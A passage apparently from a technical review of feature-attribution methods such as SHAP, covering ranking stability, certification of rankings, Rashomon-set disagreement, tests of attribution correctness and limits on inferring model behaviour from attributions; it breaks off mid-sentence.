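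Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran a similar test with a control for random variation between runs of the SHAP algorithm. The test used a random forest with 12 features, 120 people and six ways of binning age. Age's attribution changed by more than the random variation in all six, but the feature rankings barely changed. The median rank correlation between the rankings before and after binning was above 0.979, which is about the correlation produced by moving one of 12 features two places. The different datasets and models may explain some of the contrast with Hwang and colleagues' results. Hwang and colleagues' most striking figures also describe extreme cases, whereas Patel's describe typical ones.

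Patel also proves that, for this algorithm, binning age has the same effect as leaving the model unchanged and slightly altering the ages of the person being explained and the people in the background. The attribution shifts because the ages have changed, and it is correct for the altered ages.

A feature can rank first even when another feature fully determines it. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes a loan-approval model that uses both age and life stage, where every age belongs to exactly one stage. For a rejected applicant aged 35, interventional SHAP ranked life stage first, at +0.23, after evaluating the model on impossible applicants, such as a 35-year-old in the "older" stage. When Lee and colleagues allowed only consistent combinations, life stage got exactly 0 and age ranked first. Both calculations were exact, so the difference doesn't come from sampling. The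 first ranking correctly shows that the model responds to the life-stage column, while the second reflects that the column adds no information once age is known.

### Sampling error and how to certify a ranking

Exact SHAP values often take too long to compute, so most general-purpose algorithms estimate them from a random sample of feature sets. As a result, two features with similar attributions can swap places between runs. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) developed tests for whether the order at the top of a ranking is due to chance.

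An obvious approach is to compare every pair of features and correct for the number of comparisons. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, and the correction makes it hard to confirm anything. Goldwasser and Hooker instead test the feature that came first against each of the others, and take into account that they chose it because it came first. They treat the estimates as independent and normally distributed. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the leader passes if

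(φ̂₁ − φ̂₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) > z

where φ̂₁ and φ̂₂ are the two estimates, s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors, and z is 1.96 for an allowed error rate of 5 per cent. For example, suppose three features have estimates of 1.10, 1.00 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.05. The leader's margin of 0.10 is only 1.4 combined standard errors, so its first place is unconfirmed. Confirming it would take about twice as many samples, if the estimates stayed the same.

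There are two procedures for certifying more than the first place:

- Procedure 1 checks the order. It tests the first feature against all the others, then the second against all those below it, and so on until a test fails. The result is the number of places that it could confirm, which may be zero.
- Procedure 2 checks only which features belong in the top K, for a K chosen in advance. It tests every feature in the set against every feature outside it and ignores the order within the set.

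With the three estimates above, Procedure 1 confirms nothing, but Procedure 2 with K = 2 succeeds because the top two features both have estimates far above the third. Someone who only needs to know which two features to study further can stop there.

Goldwasser and Hooker also built two algorithms that keep sampling until they can certify the top K features. Repeating an ordinary test until it succeeds makes it invalid, because chance alone will eventually produce a success. SPRT-SHAP therefore uses a stricter sequential test that remains valid no matter how many times the data are checked. StableSHAP keeps the ordinary test, but whenever a pair of features fails, it discards their samples and draws a new set large enough to detect a difference of the observed size.

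Goldwasser and Hooker tested these methods on neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. They took the most common ranking over the 50 runs as the correct one. The table lists the highest error rate for any input, where an error means certifying a wrong order or set.

| Allowed error rate | Checking finished estimates | StableSHAP | SPRT-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
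| 5% | 4% | not tested | not tested |
| 10% | 8% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 12% | 20% | 8% |

No method exceeded its error limit. SPRT-SHAP made the fewest errors but was often inconclusive. It certified which features were in the top five in all ten combinations of dataset and error limit, but failed to certify their order in nine. For more than a quarter of the inputs in a German credit dataset, Procedure 1 could not confirm even the top feature at an allowed error rate of 5 per cent.

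These methods also work for global rankings, where the error comes from averaging over a limited number of cases, so they are useful even for tree models, whose SHAP values for a single prediction can be exact. However, they only account for randomness in the estimates. If an analyst fixes a background of 100 cases, they can certify the ranking for that background with more computation, but another 100 cases might give a different ranking.

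One can also report a range for each feature's rank, such as "between second and fourth", instead of testing a single order. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) develops a method for constructing such ranges for any kind of ranking.

### If the training data had been slightly different

A certified ranking may still depend on a handful of training cases. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures this dependence for decision trees and random forests. The method keeps each tree's structure fixed and adds a few hypothetical training cases with unknown outcomes. For example, if 20 of the 60 cases in a branch had the disease, one more case would change the branch's estimate from 20/60 to either 20/61 or 21/61. SHAP values are weighted sums of these estimates, so one can calculate the lowest and highest value each attribution could take,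 wherever the extra cases fell.

The model predicted no diabetes for one patient in a diabetes dataset, with attributions of size 0.137 for plasma glucose and 0.130 for BMI. With two imaginary patients added, glucose could range from 0.133 to 0.141 and BMI from 0.122 to 0.135. These ranges overlap, so the order of the two is uncertain. Both are far above the range for age, 0.053 to 0.073, which supports the claim that glucose and BMI are the top two features.

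Overlapping ranges don't prove that the order could change, because the lowest value for glucose and the highest for BMI may require different assumptions about the extra patients. Zhu and colleagues instead recommend calculating a range for the difference between the two attributions, using the same assumptions for both. They leave a detailed study of this to future work.

### Equally good models with different rankings

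More computation cannot settle a ranking if another model fits the data just as well but ranks the features differently. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given type whose loss (average error) is at or below some threshold. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Duplicated features make such conflicts unavoidable. In the earlier example with a and its copy a′, the formula wa + (2.2 − w)a′ gives the same predictions on real data for any value of w. Interventional SHAP assigns everything to a when w is 2.2 and everything to a′ when w is 0. Training produces one value of w, but the data provide no reason to prefer it over any other.

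In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when two good models disagree about the order of a pair. A ranking is faithful if it matches the model's own attributions, stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

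If two correlated features play the same role in the data, training is equally likely to favour either, so their attribution ranking will differ between two separately trained models half the time. Caraker and colleagues found that the ranking differed 48 per cent of the time on a breast cancer dataset, and that rankings were unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

The size of the leading feature's advantage can also mislead. In boosted trees, the feature that the first tree happens to use tends to stay ahead, because later trees fit only the error that remains. In a simplified theory, when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the model uses the leading one about five times as often as the other. In experiments, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Even these smaller ratios are enough to make an arbitrary order look like a real difference.

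Other studies suggest that disagreement varies widely between kinds of model. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compared full feature rankings among similarly accurate models for understanding scenes. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement averaged 0.32 among models based on pairs of objects and 0.07 among models based on graphs.

In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) studied AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that automatically train many models and return the best. For each of 28 datasets, they looked for the feature that ranked among the top few in the largest share of near-optimal models. For AutoGluon, at least one feature usually ranked that high in almost all of the models. The share was much lower for H2O. Woźnica and colleagues warn of "x-hacking", in which someone picks a model because its explanation suits them.

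Their measure can miss disagreement, because models may agree on one top feature and differ on all the others. It may also overstate the difference between the programs. The rankings used permutation importance for most models but network weights for H2O's neural networks, so some of the disagreement within H2O could come from this difference in method.

### Keeping only what all good models support

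The usual response is to average over several models. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, show how this can produce a false ranking of features. They generated data from a formula in which features 1 and 2 play exactly the same role, feature 3 has a smaller effect and feature 4 has none. They then trained five accurate neural networks and explained the networks' predictions for a case in which all four features had the same value.

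Averaging the five networks gave feature 2 an attribution of 4.65 and feature 1 an attribution of 3.90, although the formula gives no reason to rank either first. Four of the networks put feature 2 first. The fifth did not, and it had the second-lowest error, so there was no good reason to disregard its ranking. An existing measure of agreement between rankings gave both features a score of 0.87 out of 1, which makes the ranking look more certain than the evidence supports.

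Laberge and colleagues propose keeping a statement only if every model in the Rashomon set supports it. In this example, all five networks agree that features 1 and 2 each matter more than feature 3, but features 1 and 2 remain unordered relative to each other. Feature 4 is excluded because the networks disagree about whether its attribution is positive or negative. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of features but not others.

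Five networks are only a small sample of the Rashomon set. For some types of model, including additive models and random forests, Laberge and colleagues can check the entire set without listing its members:

1. Choose the highest acceptable loss.
2. For each feature, find the lowest and highest attribution that any acceptable model gives it. Keep the feature only if both have the same sign.
3. For each pair of remaining features, find the acceptable model in which the leading feature's advantage is smallest. Keep the order if the advantage never turns negative.

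For an additive model fitted by least squares, step 3 has an exact formula. The range of the advantage is centered on the best-fitting model's value, and its width is proportional to the square root of the extra loss allowed.

They applied the method to a model of house prices with 15 features, allowing an extra error of $200. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, low overall quality and a very small first floor were the most important features in all the acceptable models. The lack of a garage lowered the predicted price in the best-fitting model, but the sign of its effect varied among the acceptable models, so the partial order left it out.

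The threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Raising it lets in more models, and all of them must agree on a statement for it to remain, so fewer statements do. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of possible statements that remain at each threshold and choose a threshold where a slight increase would change that share little.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that relaxing the accuracy threshold had little effect on how well models agreed, particularly on image data. This doesn't contradict Laberge and colleagues, because the study compared models in pairs. Average agreement between pairs can stay the same as more models are included, even though adding models can only make it harder to meet a requirement that they all agree.

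Duplicated features are especially damaging to a partial order. In the family wa + (2.2 − w)a′, the mean absolute attribution of a can be anything from 0 to 1.1 or more, so a does not reliably rank above or below b, which has a mean absolute attribution of 1.0. The partial order would lose the comparison between a and b as well as the one between a and a′. Treating a and a′ as a group solves this, because the group gets 1.1 for every w. Laberge and colleagues dealt with the problem by keeping only one feature from each highly correlated pair in the house data.

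### When a decision needs a full ranking

How cautiously to treat a ranking depends on what it is for. If you want to know which features matter in the data, you have no reason to trust one good model over another, so an order that only some good models support is weak evidence. The other models are irrelevant if you want to know what one particular model did. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. Retraining could change which of them is the main reason for a rejection. For an applicant whom the existing model has already rejected, that model's attributions are still the relevant ones. The instability is a reason to question how the lender chose the model, or to name both features in the explanation.

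Some decisions require a cut-off that a partial order may not provide. A laboratory that plans to study three genes needs a list of three, but two candidates for third place may be incomparable. It could study both, or choose whichever is cheaper to test. Laberge and colleagues suggest using background knowledge to choose between incomparable features.

Averages can also break such ties without contradicting the partial order. Laberge and colleagues prove that whenever the partial order puts one feature above another, the average over any group of models from the Rashomon set does too. An analyst can therefore publish the partial order, use the average only for pairs it leaves open, and mark those rankings as provisional.

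An average alone may be enough if it is combined with a test for ties. Caraker and colleagues average over 25 or more separately trained models and treat two features as tied if they differ by less than 1.96 standard errors. This is less strict than requiring unanimity, because one unusual model cannot prevent two features from being ranked. The test would also have avoided the false order in the example with five networks. If the attributions of features 1 and 2 varied independently, the gap between 4.65 and 3.90 would be about 1.9 standard errors, just under the limit.

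A partial order is a poor way to decide which features to ignore. The missing garage dropped out because its attributions conflicted across good models, and it may have had a large effect in some of them. When overlooking a feature is worse than examining one too many, as in a safety check or an early search for disease genes, the highest attribution a feature gets in any good model is a better guide than the findings common to all of them.

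## Testing whether the attributions are correct

The summaries, plots and rankings in the previous sections are reliable only if the attributions behind them are. An attribution can mislead because the algorithm estimates its intended quantity poorly or because that quantity does not fit the question.

For the model f = 2.2a + 4bc at a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, the exact SHAP value of b is +0.5. If a sampling algorithm returned +0.3, that would be an estimation error, which more computation could fix. But even the exact value would mislead someone who wanted to know how far the prediction would fall if b were 0, because the prediction wouldn't change. Many published tests combine these two errors in a single score, so a low score doesn't show which error caused it.

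### Comparison with exact values

When a model has few features, an analyst can measure the estimation error directly:

1. Fix the model, the case and the value function v, including the background.
2. Calculate v(S) for every set of features and apply the Shapley formula.
3. Run the sampling algorithm with the same v, and record the largest difference from the exact values.
4. Repeat with other random seeds and sample sizes.

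The estimate and the exact value must use the same v. Otherwise, the test could compare a conditional estimate with an interventional exact value and count the difference in definition as an error. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) uses the same v for both in all its benchmarks. For models too large for an independent reference, it instead reports the largest violation of completeness, which is a weaker check.

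Exact Shapley values are easy to compute when there are few features. The example in *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of sampling methods, has only 14 sets of features to evaluate besides the empty set and the full one. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) ran a larger comparison, using a class of models whose exact values are quick to compute. It computed exact values for 100 cases per dataset, then estimated them with a method like KernelSHAP, using between 200 and 100,000 sampled sets. With ten features, 200 sets (about a fifth of the possible sets) reduced the relative error to about 0.005. The number of samples needed grew sharply with the number of features, so a good result with ten features is weak evidence that the estimates would be accurate with a hundred.

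*Verified SHAP* (2026) extends exact checking to some neural networks, either by computing interventional SHAP values exactly or by proving upper and lower bounds on them. A single run of KernelSHAP is much faster but doesn't show how much its estimates vary. Measuring that variation with 100 runs took between two and six minutes on three datasets. Proven bounds can also reveal errors that repetition would miss because they are the same in every run.

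### Models and data with known answers

To test whether a method's quantity is the right one, researchers build models or datasets in which they know beforehand what each feature contributes. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, used models that are sums of separate terms, so that the true contribution of each term is its value. Most attribution methods give one number per feature, though, and a term such as 4bc has two features. Their algorithm, MatchEffects, makes the two comparable:

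1. Link each term of the model to the attribution of every feature it contains.
2. Treat all terms and attributions that are connected, directly or through others, as one group.
3. Compare the sum of the terms in each group with the sum of the attributions. For SHAP, first add the mean of the terms, because SHAP measures contributions from the average.

In the running example, a forms one group, and b and c form another. When a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the groups' true contributions are 2.2 and 0. Their SHAP totals are +1.1 and −1.0, and adding the means of 1.1 and 1.0 gives 2.2 and 0, which match the true contributions exactly. An explanation that gave −1.0 to b and nothing to c would match equally well, so the test doesn't check how a method divides an interaction.

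Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas, discarded 16 that were invalid, and tested five methods on the rest. KernelSHAP came closest to the true contributions, but errors generally grew with the number of features and interactions. LIME produced explanations for only 39 per cent of the models, mainly the simpler ones, so its average error is misleadingly low. Carmichael and Scheirer then tested the methods on models trained on real data. The errors below are cosine distances, which are 0 when two sets of contributions are proportional and 1 when they are unrelated.

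| Trained model | KernelSHAP | Conditional SHAP | LIME | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, additive model | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.340 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.660 |

These scores from 2021 favour KernelSHAP partly because of how the test was designed. When a model is a sum of separate terms, interventional SHAP measures exactly each term minus its mean. Conditional SHAP measures a different quantity when features are correlated, as they are in the house data, so its larger errors don't prove that it estimated that quantity badly.

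Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, avoided having to define exact true attributions. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, to make 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, which is about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. A sound method should therefore give the objects higher attributions in the object network. Their benchmark, BAM, has three scores:

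- The model contrast score is the average attribution of the object's pixels in the object network minus that in the scene network.
- The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the scene network's attributions are lower for the pasted object than for the patch of scene it covers.
- The input independence rate is the share of images in which a region's attribution changes by less than 10 per cent when the researchers add a dog-like pattern that barely affects the network's output.

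Grad-CAM, which derives a coarse map of important regions from a late layer of the network, did well on all three. Plain gradients did well on the last two but had low model contrast. Most of the other methods, including Integrated Gradients, gave the useless dog pattern much higher attributions in over 80 per cent of images. However, Yang and Kim discarded all negative attributions, so a method would also have failed if its positive and negative attributions to the dog cancelled out.

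Newer benchmarks differ mainly in where the known answer comes from. Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, took it from the data. They generated 24 datasets with two features each. In half of them the outcome follows an exclusive-or rule, which needs both features, so they set the true importance of each at 0.5. But a random forest trained on one of these datasets was only 85 per cent accurate, and its built-in importance scores were 0.69 and 0.31. If the forest relied more on one feature, a method that described it correctly would score worse. Their finding that SHAP methods "always favor one feature over the other" may therefore partly reflect what the forests learned.

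*AGOP-IxG* (2026) limits this problem by scoring only cases that the trained network classifies correctly, about 921 of 1,000 for a linear rule with 20 features, but a network can still reach the right class for the wrong reasons. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) removes the problem by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network has one specific behaviour, such as a feature that cancels the effect of another or a feature whose value of zero matters. Tests on these known models exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method.

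In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) derive the correct attributions from the trained model's behaviour. They generate tables, time series and black-and-white images from which they can cleanly remove a component, and define that component's true importance as the resulting change in the model's output. They tested nine widely used methods and found significant limitations.

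This definition also builds in a choice about how to credit interactions. When a, b and c are all 1, setting either b or c to 0 lowers the prediction by 4, so each would have a true importance of 4, although the term 4bc adds only 4 in total. A method that satisfies completeness can't match both numbers, so even a perfect estimate of a SHAP value would be marked wrong.

### Deletion, insertion and retraining

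Nobody has a known answer for an ordinary model trained on real data. The usual substitute is a deletion test, which checks whether removing the features with the highest attributions changes the prediction quickly:

1. Rank the features of a case by attribution.
2. Replace them with a neutral value one after another, or in batches, starting from the top.
3. Record the prediction at each step, and calculate the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better.

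An insertion test starts from a fully neutral input and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps for 224-by-224-pixel images and replaces deleted pixels with the dataset's average colour. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area and averages the difference over 1,000 images. It repeats the evaluation with a second kind of replacement because earlier work found the scores sensitive to such settings.

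The running example shows how sensitive they can be. When a, b and c are all 1, the prediction is 6.2 and the SHAP values are 1.1, 1.5 and 1.5. The table gives the deletion area for three deletion orders, with deleted features replaced by either 0 or their mean of 0.5.

| Order of deletion | Area, replacing with 0 | Area, replacing with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, a (the SHAP ranking) | 2.50 | 3.85 |
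| a, b, c | 2.37 | 4.12 |
| b, a, c | 1.77 | 3.82 |

The SHAP ranking does worse than the order a, b, c when deleted features are replaced with zeros, and better when they are replaced with means. It isn't the best of the three orders with either replacement, even though the SHAP values are exact, because deleting c achieves less once b is gone. A deletion test measures how well a method finds an efficient order of removal, which isn't what a SHAP value measures. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the ranking of whole methods on deletion and insertion tests also depends heavily on the replacement.

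Deletion, like shuffling, can produce unrealistic inputs, and accuracy may fall for that reason, as Yang and Kim point out. Someone can also exploit this weakness to hide a model's bias. Carmichael and Scheirer cite a model that detects the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP create and gives unbiased outputs for them, while still making biased decisions on real cases. Sarpong and Commey add that manipulation can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the prediction.

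The ROAR (remove and retrain) test avoids the strange inputs by retraining. Researchers delete the top-ranked features from every case, train a new model on what remains and measure the loss of accuracy. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that in the original 2019 study, many popular methods did no better than random rankings, and the order of the methods varied between datasets.

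Retraining a model without a column produces a different model from the one the attributions describe. If the original model uses only one of two identical columns, deleting that column won't make the retrained model less accurate, because it can use the other. A correct attribution would then look like a mistake. Retraining is better evidence about which columns contain information that the others don't.

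Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, and they report that studies of such metrics have repeatedly found many of them unreliable. Anyone who claims that one method is "more faithful" than another therefore needs to state the test, the replacement value and the data.

### Randomising the model's weights

Some methods for explaining image classifiers produce nearly the same picture whatever the network has learned, often by tracing the edges of objects. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that this was true of guided backpropagation, one of the methods that Yang and Kim later tested. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes the two checks they proposed. The more common one works as follows:

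1. Calculate attributions for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of its last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before, and so on back to the input.
3. Recalculate the attributions at each stage and measure how similar they are to the originals.

One check replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and compares the attributions before and after. If the attributions stay similar, they can't depend much on what the network learned. The other check retrains the network on shuffled labels and makes the same comparison.

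*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16, an image classifier. For SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, the attributions before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00, so the ranking of the pixels hardly changed. Their structural similarity was only 0.45 to 0.56, which on its own would have suggested a substantial change. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which ran the check on 565 images, deliberately leaves out structural similarity.

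The choice of measure can also make a changed map look unchanged. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a medical imaging model with a built-in attribution map. After full randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, but the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps of positive numbers have high cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are, so a check should include a rank-based measure.

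A method that returned random numbers would pass this check, as would one that got every sign wrong, so passing is only weak evidence that a method's attributions are correct. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the check to Aurora, a weather forecasting model, and every method's attributions collapsed once the whole network was random. The paper rightly treats passing as necessary for trustworthy attributions but not as proof that they are scientifically valid. The check is most useful for methods that work through a network's internal layers. LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's outputs, so when randomisation makes the output independent of the input, their attributions automatically become constant.

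### Why methods disagree

Analysts often run several methods on the same prediction and hope the results match. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree. All but one thought the numbers from different methods could not be compared directly. They cared about whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order and their signs.

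Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The first four in the table below apply to the k features with the largest absolute attributions, and the other two apply to any chosen set. The last column compares SHAP with the plain gradient for the case a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, using k = 2 for the first four measures and all three features for the last two. The SHAP values are +1.1, +0.5 and −1.5, and the gradients are 2.2, 0 and 4.

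| Measure | What it calculates | SHAP and gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top-k features that both methods include | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both include in the same position | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 1 |
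| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both put in the same order | 1 |

SHAP and the gradient give c opposite signs, and both are right. The gradient is positive because raising c would raise the prediction, while the SHAP value is negative because c is below its average.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple cases. For a classifier of news texts, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole segments, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of only 0.001 when the features were single pixels. Rank agreement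 is strict, since swapping two neighbouring features counts as two failures, and less strict versions showed slightly less disagreement.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most of this disagreement comes from what the methods measure, not from how well they measure it. They sort methods for neural networks into four groups:

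- Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to each feature.
- Gradient × Input and most forms of layer-wise relevance propagation measure contributions from a fixed reference, often zero.
- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT measure contributions from a reference that the analyst chooses.
- Shapley-based methods measure contributions from the average prediction.

The running example supports this view. For the case a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives +2.2, 0 and 0, which are very different from the SHAP values. With each feature's mean of 0.5 as the baseline, it gives +1.1, +0.5 and −1.5, which match the SHAP values exactly.

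Koenen and Wright simulated outcomes from 12 features with known effects, trained networks on the data 200 times, and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects over 1,000 cases. Gradients matched the true effects poorly. Most of the other methods matched them well and largely agreed with each other once the features were centred on zero, although those that use zero as the reference did worse on non-linear effects. In a separate simulation, however, where only 10 of 20 features mattered, gradients were among the best methods at identifying those 10. The simulations had no interactions or correlated features, so they can't show that baselines explain most disagreement in real data.

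Interactions between features are another source of disagreement between attribution methods. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) proves that partial dependence, interventional SHAP and a version of permutation importance agree whenever a model is additive. When features interact, partial dependence leaves the interaction out, SHAP divides it equally among the features involved, and permutation importance assigns the full interaction to each of them. In the running example, with importance measured as a mean square, feature a scores 1.21 on all three methods, while feature b scores 1.00 on partial dependence, 1.25 on SHAP and 2.00 on permutation importance. Feature a therefore ranks above b by partial dependence and below it by the other two.

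Laberge and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of bike rentals. The working-day feature ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP, but had no importance by partial dependence. It matters mostly in combination with other features, such as the hour. They advise publishing all three rankings together, since differences between them reveal interactions. They also reduce the disagreement by dividing the data into regions with less interaction, as GADGET does.

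When features are correlated, interventional and conditional attributions can disagree even about a feature with no interactions, as *GRANITE* (2026) shows for a simple linear term. An analyst with two conflicting explanations should first give both methods the same background, the same way of filling in absent features and enough samples. If the explanations still conflict, the methods are probably computing different quantities, and the analyst has to decide which quantity fits the question.

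Agreement between methods is also limited evidence that their attributions are correct. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, warns that methods in high agreement can still all be wrong. For example, two methods may agree closely when both use an unsuitable baseline.

### Matching the test to the claim

A method can pass a test that is irrelevant to the claim an analyst wants to make. The table shows how the main tests relate to the three kinds of claim: readings, value-attribution relations and comparisons.

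| Test | Claims it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Error against exact values | All three, if the errors are small compared with the effect claimed | Whether the quantity fits the question |
| Sign agreement | Readings such as the share of positive cases | Sizes, and the shape of a value-attribution relation |
| Rank agreement and pairwise rank agreement | Comparisons within a case | Signs, and the shape of a value-attribution relation |
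| Correlation with known effects, one feature at a time | Value-attribution relations | Comparisons between features |
| Deletion and insertion | Comparisons, as an order for removing features | The shape of a value-attribution relation |
| Retraining | Comparisons of how much irreplaceable information features carry | Which features the existing model uses |
| Weight randomisation | None directly, though failure casts doubt on all three | Whether attributions that change are correct |

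If a claim is about how often one feature has a positive attribution, the analyst should calculate sign agreement for that feature across all the cases. Krishna and colleagues' version covers only the top k features of each case, and an average over several features can hide one whose signs are unreliable.

Two methods can agree on the sign and rank of every attribution and still produce dependence plots with different shapes. For example, cubing every attribution in a table preserves the signs and the order of the features by size within each case, but it turns a straight line in a dependence plot into a curve. To test a claim about shape, an analyst can subtract each method's mean to remove differences in baseline, then plot both methods' attributions against the feature's values.

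## Inferring how the model will behave from its attributions

A positive attribution, even an exact one, doesn't by itself show that raising the feature would raise the prediction, though people often conclude that it does. For example, a loan applicant whose income has an attribution of +0.3 might expect a higher income to improve the score further. But the attribution compares the prediction with an average over the background, and models that respond to income in opposite ways can have the same average.

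### One attribution, opposite responses

Suppose a model has a single feature, x, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the background has the same distribution. Here are two such models:

- f₁(x) = x
- f₂ rises in a straight line from −0.4 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.6, and then equals 1.6 − x.

Both models return 0.8 at x = 0.8, and both have an average output of 0.5. The output of f₂ averages 0.3 over the first 60 per cent of the range and 0.8 over the rest, so its overall average is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the prediction minus the average output, so it is +0.3 for both models. Yet raising x from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the output of f₁ by 0.1 and lowers that of f₂ by 0.1.

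Different choices for the two parts of the range give more examples. Every model in this table returns 0.8 at x = 0.8.

| Output from x = 0 to 0.6 | Output from x = 0.6 to 1 | Attribution at x = 0.8 | Effect of raising x to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (this is f₁) | x | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Line from −0.4 to 1 (this is f₂) | 1.6 − x | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Line from −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Line from 0.6 to 1 | 1.6 − x | 0 | −0.1 |
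| Line from 1.6 to 1 | 1.6 − x | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The top three models have the same attribution but respond differently. The bottom two respond exactly as f₂ does, with attributions of 0 and −0.3. So an attribution of zero doesn't prove that the model is insensitive to the feature, just as a mean absolute attribution of zero over the real cases doesn't make a feature safe to discard. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials that inferred from Shapley values close to zero that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

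An attribution's sign can mislead even when the model is a straight line, as with blood pressure in the earlier example of ten patients. An analyst who knows the model is a line can correct for this by dividing the attribution by the feature's value minus its mean. For f₁, this gives the correct slope at both x = 0.8 (0.3/0.3 = 1) and x = 0.2 (−0.3/−0.3 = 1). For f₂ at x = 0.8, the correction also gives 1, but the slope there is −1.

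### Inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects a wide class of methods and models. They treat the user's inference as a hypothesis test about how the output changes when one feature moves within a set distance of its current value. The null hypothesis might be that raising the feature raises the output, and the alternative that it lowers the output. The user knows the case, the background and the attributions, and uses some rule, possibly a randomized one, to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis.

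Two numbers measure the quality of a rule. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate each for the least favourable model, so a rule scores well only if it works for every model the user considers possible. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects 30 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 for any other guessing probability too, so a rule is better than guessing only if their sum exceeds 1.

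Their main theorem is that no rule can do so if it relies on attributions from a complete and linear method:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

This is because a rule that depends on the attribution gets the same input, +0.3, from the models f₁ and f₂, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability q for both. The null hypothesis is true of f₁, so specificity is at most 1 − q. The alternative is true of f₂, so sensitivity is at most q.

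A method is linear, in this sense, if it gives each feature in an additive model the attribution it would get if its own term were the whole model. Interventional SHAP is complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients under mild smoothness conditions. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

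The theorem makes two assumptions:

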